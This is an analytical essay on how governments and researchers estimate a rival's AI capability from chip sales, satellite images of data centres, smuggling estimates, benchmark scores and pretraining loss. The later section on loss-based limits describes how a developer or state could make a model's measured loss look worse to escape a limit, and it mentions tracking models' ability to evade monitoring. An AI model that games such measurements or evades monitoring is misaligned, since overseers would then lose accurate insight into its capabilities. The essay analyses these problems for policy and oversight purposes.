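The data centre is the nearest equivalent in AI to a missile launcher. It is full of specialised chips, takes many months to build and can draw as much power as a city. Governments keep their estimates of foreign AI secret. The best public estimates come largely from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chips, data centres and models using commercial satellite pictures, company accounts and published test scores. Intelligence services can presumably do better, but outsiders do not know by how much.

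### Counting chips

A handful of companies design nearly all the chips used to train advanced AI models, and the American ones publish accounts every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales estimates how many chips Nvidia and AMD sell from the revenue they report. Most companies don't disclose exactly how many chips they sell, so the margin of error is often wide.

Some chips are many times faster than others, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One unit is the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, about two million billion simple operations a second. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the rise in the total computing power shipped at 100%, because the newer chips were faster. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology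 newsletter ChinaTalk, cautions that operations per second are an incomplete measure.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI computing power at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

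Huawei makes China's best-known AI chips but does not publish its sales of them. Epoch AI estimates its output from its supply of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce part that feeds data to each chip. Nvidia has about 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Estimates like these can be badly wrong without changing which company is ahead. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory in 2028, its output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

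### Reading a data centre from space

Sales figures do not show where the chips went, so analysts also look for the data centres that house them. An AI data centre gives off so much heat that its cooling equipment usually stands outside, where it appears in pictures as rows of boxes with fans on top. Diesel backup generators and an electricity substation help distinguish the site from a warehouse. In China the substation is often indoors, but its cables are still visible.

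The number and size of the fans on a data centre's cooling towers indicate how much heat the site can shed, and so roughly how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres gives the example of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. A photograph shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and Epoch AI's model predicts a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW) from them. The water flow in the building's permit corresponds to about 212 MW.

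Estimating the number of chips from power is harder. Suppose an analyst estimates from pictures that a site's computers can draw 100 MW, and believes that they use 1,000-watt chips, with the rest of the equipment adding 74%. At 1,740 watts per chip, the site holds about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which here gives a range of about 41,000 to 80,000 chips.

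Mistaking the type of chip can cause a larger error. Colossus 2, the American company SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt, based on figures from Epoch AI's directory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 480, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). An analyst who knew only the Chinese site's power draw and assumed it held American chips would estimate about two and a half times its actual compute.

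Other documents can catch some mistakes. For one site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on each building's power capacity, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. In Wisconsin, its analysts first mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Permits helped in many American cases, but local governments in other countries often publish less. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite pictures as an independent check because permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own.

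Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites in November 2025, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its coverage had risen to 46%, and it was 90% confident that the true share was between 30% and 79%. The range is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. Many sites below 100 MW are missing, and some Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside.

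Data on China are less complete. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data as a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned construction.

The largest sites grow so fast that old pictures of them can be misleading. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million by November 2026. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It has risen more slowly because newer chips do more computation per watt.

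Some of Epoch AI's June estimates lasted better than others. Its June list forecast about a million H100-equivalents at Abilene by 1 November, and the November directory gave 1,019,000. The June list also put Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at 760,000, the largest in the world. In November Prometheus was not among the five largest sites, the smallest of which had 637,000, so Epoch AI had evidently revised its estimate downwards.

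Satellite images also cannot show who is using the chips. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from other companies, often on secret terms. Epoch AI's June list gives no user for one of the five largest sites by power, which is in Johor, Malaysia.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied some anyway. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests*, 2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports the same estimate as a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000, a fortyfold difference.

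CNAS's estimate has a wide range because it is the product of two uncertain numbers, how many dealers sold banned chips in China and how many chips each sold in a year. Journalists had found dozens of dealers, and CNAS used a range of 38 to 150 for 2024. The range for each dealer's sales was much wider, from about 200 to 12,000 chips, because some dealers sold a few at a time and others sold thousands.

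Epoch AI also estimated smuggling from the supply side, using indictments and press investigations that described chips leaving legitimate supply chains. These covered nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, though the second adjustment is mostly guesswork. It considered detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible, so 100,000 detected chips could imply a total of anywhere from 125,000 to a million.

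It combined the two methods and estimated that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, so China has about 9% of the world total. China's share would be about 7% at the low end of the range and 13% at the high end. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, but China's share of the world's AI compute is modest across this range.

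Shipping records offer another kind of clue. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced chips through six months of government records and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly how many of the rest reached China.

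On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he described a new tool to help detect smuggling but said that no company could stop it alone.

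Huang's testimony established that smuggling happens, but not its scale. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, called Huang's replies evasive and said he gave no useful answer. Huang said he had probably learned of possible smuggling in about 2025. By CNAS's median estimate, 140,000 chips had already gone to China by then. If the manufacturer noticed so late, a foreign government relying on sales figures would not have noticed sooner.

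These estimates also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. McGuire reports that US rules issued on 16 November banned China from renting large quantities of the chips it may not buy. Before that, a Chinese developer could legally train a model on chips rented in Malaysia without adding to China's chip count.

### Released models and their scores

A country's hardware shows roughly what it could build, though developers can get very different results from the same chips. Released models are more direct evidence of capability, meaning what an AI system can do when well used. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Developers usually publish their models' scores in a technical paper at release, and outsiders publish rankings.

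A developer can choose which scores to publish. Its model may also have seen public test problems during training, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to avoid both problems when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two that are not fully public. The table gives some of the scores from CAISI (2026), as percentages of tasks solved, alongside those of two American models.

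| Benchmark | What it tests | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | Scientific reasoning | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (non-public) | Translating programs between languages | 78 | 60 | 44 |

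DeepSeek V4 matches or slightly outperforms Opus 4.6 on the first three tests but is far behind on the two that developers could not easily have trained on.

To combine such results, CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that model i solves task j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)),

where θ_i is the model's ability and δ_j the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the scores and converts abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On a task that GPT-5.5 would solve nine times out of ten, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about four times out of ten. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested a lag of about two months.

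GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), took first place in a global coding ranking, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a summary of research by Bloomberg Intelligence. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI built.

### Running a rival's model

CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 so thoroughly because DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, whereas Cold War analysts could never fire a Soviet missile themselves. CAISI ran V4 on Nvidia chips in the cloud with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check its setup, it first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

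If a developer keeps a model's weights private, a tester has to send questions to the developer's servers. The developer can then record the questions, change the model or cut off access. A tester who has the weights can use secret problems without revealing them, repeat any test and measure running costs. CAISI found that, on seven benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability.

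Even when testers have a model's weights, its score partly depends on their methods. CAISI's results on a well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because it gives models different instructions, software tools and limits on how much text they can process. A rival that ran the same model with better tools might get better performance from it, so the results are best read as a minimum estimate of the model's capabilities.

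Outsiders can sometimes test a model before its weights are published. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Before that date, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found the model significantly less capable than the leading models at cyberattack tasks.

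Open weights help American observers more than Chinese ones. The strongest Chinese models tend to be open, while the leading American developers keep theirs closed, so Beijing mostly has to test American models through the developers' own services. A government's test results can inform a shared estimate only if it publishes them. In an August letter, US congressman Ro Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on how Chinese models manipulate their output (Khanna 2026).

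### Estimates of the gap

In 2026, estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones ranged from about two months to nine. Besides the CAISI results, the table includes DeepSeek's own judgment and other estimates reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. It also includes figures from the state newspaper China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026) and a technology site (Ahmed, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

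| Source of the estimate | Date in 2026 | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's benchmarks, as CAISI read them | April | About 2 months | Tests DeepSeek chose |
| DeepSeek's technical paper | April | 3 to 6 months | Its own assessment |
| Estimates cited by the Council on Foreign Relations | Spring | About 7 months | Not specified |
| CAISI | May | About 8 months | Public and non-public tests |
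| Bloomberg Intelligence | June | 6% | Performance scores |
| Khanna | August | Possibly 3 to 6 months | Not specified |
| China Daily | October | About 3% | Performance scores |
| Epoch AI | October | 6 to 7 months | Open against closed models, cyber tasks |
| Ahmed | November | Up to 9 months | Possible future gap |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different units. A percentage measures the distance between scores, while a number of months measures how long the leader took to cover that distance. If the best American model scores 80 and the best Chinese one 75.2, the shortfall is 6%. That gap is 2.4 months if American scores have been rising by 2 points a month, and eight months if they have been rising by 0.6. Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% and CAISI's eight months could therefore describe the same situation. Scores also bunch near the top of an easy test, so a 3%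 gap there can correspond to a large difference on harder work.

Most of the remaining difference between estimates comes from the choice of tests, as it did between DeepSeek's figure of two months and CAISI's of eight. Epoch AI's figure covers only cyber tasks and compares open models with closed ones, so it is not strictly a national comparison. Dates also matter, because scores jump when someone releases a strong model. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap fell from 9% to 6% between May and June. The Council on Foreign Relations thought in the spring that the real gap might be widening, as American companies used AI to speed up their own research.

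Some sources also have an interest in how large the gap appears. A Chinese newspaper has reason to report a narrow gap, and an American agency has less reason to do so. Interest does not explain every estimate, however, since DeepSeek conceded a longer lag in its paper than CAISI inferred from its own benchmarks. CAISI's figure deserves the most weight for DeepSeek V4 because CAISI fixed its tests in advance. But it is weaker as a shared estimate because CAISI has not released PortBench, one of the tests that lowered DeepSeek's results most, so Chinese researchers cannot repeat that test.

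### What the signs establish together

Estimates for both hardware and released models suggest that China trails the United States. The only Chinese site in Epoch AI's June list was Alibaba's at Zhangbei, with about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. The largest American sites passed that size between September 2024 and February 2025, roughly 11 to 16 months earlier. China may have a larger site that Epoch AI has not found, so the true hardware lag may be shorter. The better-supported estimates of the lag in released models are six to eight months.

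This picture is fair and probably good enough for the loose standard that balancing requires. DeepSeek, China Daily and CAISI all put American models ahead. Their estimates of the gap differ by a few months, and a government could check them by running the open models itself. The agreement covers only data centres that outsiders have found and models that developers have released, not concealed sites or stronger unreleased models.

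## Why the same hardware can yield very different capability

A government that has counted a rival's chips still has to work out what the rival can do with them. Two developers with identical data centres can build models of very different strength if one has better training methods, and a satellite cannot photograph a method. Researchers combine hardware and methods in a quantity called effective compute:

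effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Physical compute is the amount of computing work done, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of that work. A developer whose methods are four times as efficient as a competitor's needs 10^25 operations to match what the competitor gets from 4 × 10^25.

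### How the uncertainties multiply

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast methods improve by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using a formula much like the one CAISI used to compare DeepSeek V4 with American models. It found that algorithmic efficiency was rising about sixfold a year, faster than earlier studies had suggested. At that rate, if a model takes 6 × 10^25 operations to train this year, developers should be able to train an equally good one next year with 10^25.

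Suppose an analyst knows a rival's hardware to within a factor of 2, and thinks the rival may have a secret lead or lag in methods of up to six months. If better methods multiply effective compute sixfold a year, six months is worth a factor of √6, or about 2.4. A rival with twice the expected hardware and a six-month lead would have 4.9 times as much effective compute as the analyst's best guess. With half the hardware and a six-month lag, it would have 1/4.9 of the best guess, so the highest value is 24 times the lowest.

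In general, if the analyst knows the hardware to within a factor h, and the rival's methods may be m months ahead or behind, the estimate can be wrong in either direction by a factor of

h × 6^(m/12).

The table gives that factor for several cases.

| Hardware known | No hidden lead or lag | Up to 3 months | Up to 6 months | Up to 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Within a factor of 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
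| Within a factor of 2 | 2 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 12 |

Perfect knowledge of the hardware would shrink the 24-fold span to sixfold, and no satellite could shrink it further.

The 24-fold span is a worst case, because both errors have to reach their limits in the same direction. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, a more realistic range is about 3.1 times either way, a span of nearly tenfold. If methods improved threefold a year instead of sixfold, the worst case would fall to 3.5 times either way.

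A hidden lead of six months is plausible. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year.

An error in effective compute can also be expressed as time. In a 2025 article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that compute for pretraining, the first stage of training, was growing four- to fivefold a year. If methods also improved sixfold a year, effective compute at the leading developers would grow about 27-fold a year, and an error of 4.9 times would equal about six months of progress. An analyst who estimated from hardware evidence alone that a rival was six months behind could not rule out that it was level or a year behind. If physical compute were not growing, the same error would equal nearly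 eleven months.

### The surprise of DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had appeared in preview four months earlier and whose training method OpenAI had not published. A week later Nvidia's share price fell by 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors had to consider that strong models might need far fewer chips than expected.

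DeepSeek had reported training V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 Nvidia chips in just under two months, at a rental cost of about $5.6 million. That figure covered only the final training run, not the research and experiments before it, so commentators were wrong to quote it as the full price of the model. The cluster was still strikingly small. At the 1,740 watts per chip used in the earlier example, it would draw less than 4 MW, and public surveys miss many sites below 100 MW.

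Much of R1's strength came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Epoch AI cites an experimental version, R1-Zero, which scored 10% on a competition mathematics exam before this stage and 71% after 8,000 steps of it. The extra training took only about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. Epoch AI's best guess is that the additional training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o.

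Observers disagreed about why DeepSeek's R1 was so capable. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American company Scale AI, said he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100 chips, which American export rules barred it from buying. Others credited DeepSeek's engineers. A strong model is consistent with either explanation, but each calls for a different response. If DeepSeek had smuggled chips, Washington could try to enforce its export controls better, but if it had found better methods, tighter controls would slow it less than American officials expected.

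Developers can also use compute in ways that the usual counts leave out. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. An analyst who knew only the student's training compute would badly underestimate its capabilities. Developers may also use one model to write training text for another. Epoch AI reports that generating this text accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining compute for Microsoft's phi-4.

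### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Some took considerably fewer. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

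Outsiders knew roughly how good these models were because they could use them, but they were wrong about how Anthropic had made them. Suppose analysts believe that a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train when it took 10^26. The developer's methods are then three times as efficient as analysts think, and it could train a much stronger model just by using as much compute as they believe it has already used. A rival that relied on their estimate would underestimate how quickly the developer could improve, even if it judged the developer's current strength correctly.

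The disclosure gives only an upper limit for most models, so outsiders still cannot calculate Anthropic's efficiency. A company may also enjoy looking efficient, and McCandlish said Anthropic believed it trained models more efficiently than its competitors, although it could not see their data. But the announcement was more than a boast, because developers usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons. Since June Anthropic had also recommended that regulators lower their threshold for scrutiny from 10^26 operations to 10^25, which could bring more of its own models under regulation.

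A training run of about 10^26 operations is small relative to the hardware that analysts can see. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at a third of full speed would need about 17 days. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, would need less than two. By the estimates of smuggled chips described earlier, China has the equivalent of roughly two million H100s, so a run of this size would occupy about 5% of its chips for those 17 days. Analysts therefore learn little from counting chips about whether a major power can train a model on that scale, because any of them can.

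### Why a score depends on the budget

Developers can also improve a trained model's results by giving it more test-time compute, which is the compute it uses while working on a task. With more of it, a model can write a longer chain of reasoning, make several attempts, or divide a problem among many copies of itself.

Imagine a model that writes a correct program on 5% of its attempts, and a checker that recognises a correct program. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

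1 − (1 − 0.05)^n,

which is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and over 99% for a hundred. The model's weights are the same in each case. A tester who allows one attempt will call the model poor at the task, and a tester who allows a hundred will call it excellent. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and many tasks have no reliable checker. Extra compute therefore helps most in fields such as mathematics, programming and cyberattacks, where a system can tell whether it is making progress.

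Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, explains that early reasoning models improved with more compute per task only up to the amount they had used in training. If a model had never written more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text that models read and write) on one problem during training, a million would help it no more than 100,000 would. Tillman thinks developers have begun over the past year to build models that keep improving well beyond that point, at least in some fields. Tillman calls this compute extrapolation and suspects that in many cases it has no fixed ceiling, or only an extremely high one.

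Compute extrapolation makes it even clearer that a test score is a minimum. If a full set of tests costs $10,000 at an ordinary budget, running it with a thousand times the compute costs $10 million. Few testers will pay that, but an intelligence service with one important target might. Outsiders also cannot tell from a model whether it is extrapolating, because they do not know how much compute it used per task in training. Two governments could honestly test the same open model with different budgets and reach different estimates of its strength.

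Better software tools also raise a model's results, as CAISI's tests suggested. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's models much better at programming without additional training.

### When developers cannot measure their own models

A developer can run its own model with any budget it likes and still be unsure what the model can do, partly because scores bunch near the top of an easy test. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when the test appeared in 2020, and that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest legitimate score is around 93%.

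METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to avoid this ceiling by giving models tasks of different lengths, judged by how long a skilled person would need, and estimating the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This works well when a model completes short tasks and fails long ones. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few failures to show where its limit lay. According to Understanding AI, the estimate ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

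The upper end of that range was a projection beyond the evidence. In early 2026 the set contained only about 230 tasks, and none would have taken a person more than 30 hours. The result also depended on the curve the analysts fitted. Reasonable alternatives lowered the estimate for recent models by up to 35%. Some of those alternatives doubled the estimated length of tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time.

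By November the problem had worsened. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks are slow and expensive to build because someone has to time skilled people completing them. If each task takes a person a month, the test would need months of skilled work before anyone could give it to a model.

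Access to a company's confidential data helps less than one might expect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used such data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about how to combine it. The assessment covered the pace of research rather than the ability of one model, but the two are closely linked. If a company's own researchers are this uncertain about how much its models contribute, a foreign government has little hope of a precise answer.

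This uncertainty differs from that in Fearon's account of war, where each state knows its own strength and hides it. An AI developer may hide some of what it knows about its capabilities and be mistaken about the rest, and its government may make the same mistake. Neither side then has a correct estimate, so they cannot reach one even by sharing everything they know.

### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

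In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that does not depend on choosing tests. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining. During pretraining a model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to guess each next token. Its pretraining loss is its average error on text that it has not seen:

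loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p_i),

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Pachocki uses the term log-perplexity for the same quantity.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses the natural logarithm and averages over tokens, as is usual, these losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40% and the later model 47%. Small improvements in prediction have accompanied large gains in ability, probably because the remaining errors involve text that is hard to predict without understanding it.

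Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and writes that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Loss can reflect this kind of progress because no one has to guess beforehand what a model will learn. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

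Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* praised the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Both curves include unreleased models, and OpenAI's fell much faster in 2026. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit.

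His main objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The table shows combined scores from many benchmarks for four OpenAI models, taken from Lorica and from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
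| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o's | 149 |

A limit on loss could block GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. An outsider who ranked the four models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, although it came third in capability.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse by changing how it trains the model, without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A very capable model could learn never to write the letter Z, so that it gives zero probability to every token containing that letter and its loss is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one. A state would want its loss to look high if it were trying to escape a limit, and low if it were trying to impress its rivals.

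Kaplan expects a limit on loss to push developers into doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. This shift would also make AI power harder to observe, since more progress would come from reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

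Pretraining loss seems to miss much of the improvement in models' capabilities. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open models with the same pretraining loss but different release dates. Their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov does not know whether this also holds for the leading closed models. OpenAI's record suggests that the share of improvement that loss misses can be even higher for a time. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the improvement came from other stages of training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

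Comparing developers by loss is also difficult because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a 1,000-word passage into 1,300 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, while another divides it into 1,700 tokens and has a loss of 0.65 per token. The second has the lower loss per token, but the first predicts the passage better, with a loss per word of 1.04 against 1.11. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit on loss. OpenAI researchers replied that this was not hard to adjust for.

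The arithmetic is right, but losses are comparable only when measured on the same text. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Even OpenAI's own curve may not be consistent, because GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for this, and notes that it tested its models on only a small amount of unseen text.

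Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a common set of text for all the leading companies. This seems feasible for American developers that already trust the same auditors. A Chinese and an American developer would have more trouble agreeing on an auditor, and each would have to let that auditor run its unreleased models. Without such access, rivals can neither confirm nor refute the loss a developer publishes.

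### What hardware still decides

Better methods do not make chips unimportant, because developers need chips to find better methods. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and the number they can run depends on their hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

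In this model, a developer with the same labour as its competitor but a tenth of the research compute would improve its methods at about 35% of the competitor's speed. This figure depends on the model's exponents, but Tadepalli's main conclusion does not. METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more compute, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half.

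Some methods also work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. The two terms in the formula for effective compute are therefore not fully independent. A state with little hardware would gain less from such a technique even if it stole the details, so its capability is less likely to be far above the best guess than the worked example suggests.

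Hardware matters most directly for running models. With ten times as many chips, a state can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model, or give each copy ten times the test-time compute. If performance keeps rising with test-time compute, the state with more chips has the more capable system even when both states' models have identical weights. Test-time compute therefore makes individual scores less reliable but makes a state's total stock of chips more informative.

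That stock also limits how wrong an estimate of relative power can be. At a sixfold annual improvement in methods, a developer with half its competitor's compute could catch up with a lead in methods of less than five months. With a tenth of the compute, it would need a lead of more than 15 months, which is hard to keep secret and much longer than the four months between o1 and R1. Analysts can therefore be fairly confident about who is ahead when the hardware gap is large, but much less confident when it is small.

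Epoch AI expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that use the most compute. It concludes that compute can help regulators identify which models deserve scrutiny, even if it cannot predict how good they will be. Developers also decide before training begins roughly how much compute they will use, and auditors can check the amount afterwards.

A country's total compute is worth estimating, but how developers divide their chips among training, research and serving customers is currently mostly secret. A developer can also move chips from serving customers to research without building anything that a satellite could photograph. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the division and describes a plan to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor it.

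## Hidden projects and copied models

The estimates so far depend on the assumptions that analysts know where a rival's chips are and that the rival built its own models. Either assumption can be wrong. A government might run an undiscovered data centre, do secret work at a known one, or finish a strong model and keep it for its own use. It might also copy another developer's model, which takes little hardware and involves nothing a satellite could photograph.

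| What a state hides | What may give it away | What outsiders still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| A whole data centre | Construction, heat, power supply, missing chips, suppliers, staff | What the chips are computing |
| Secret work at a known site | Staff, internal records, swings in power use | How the site divides its chips between customers and research |
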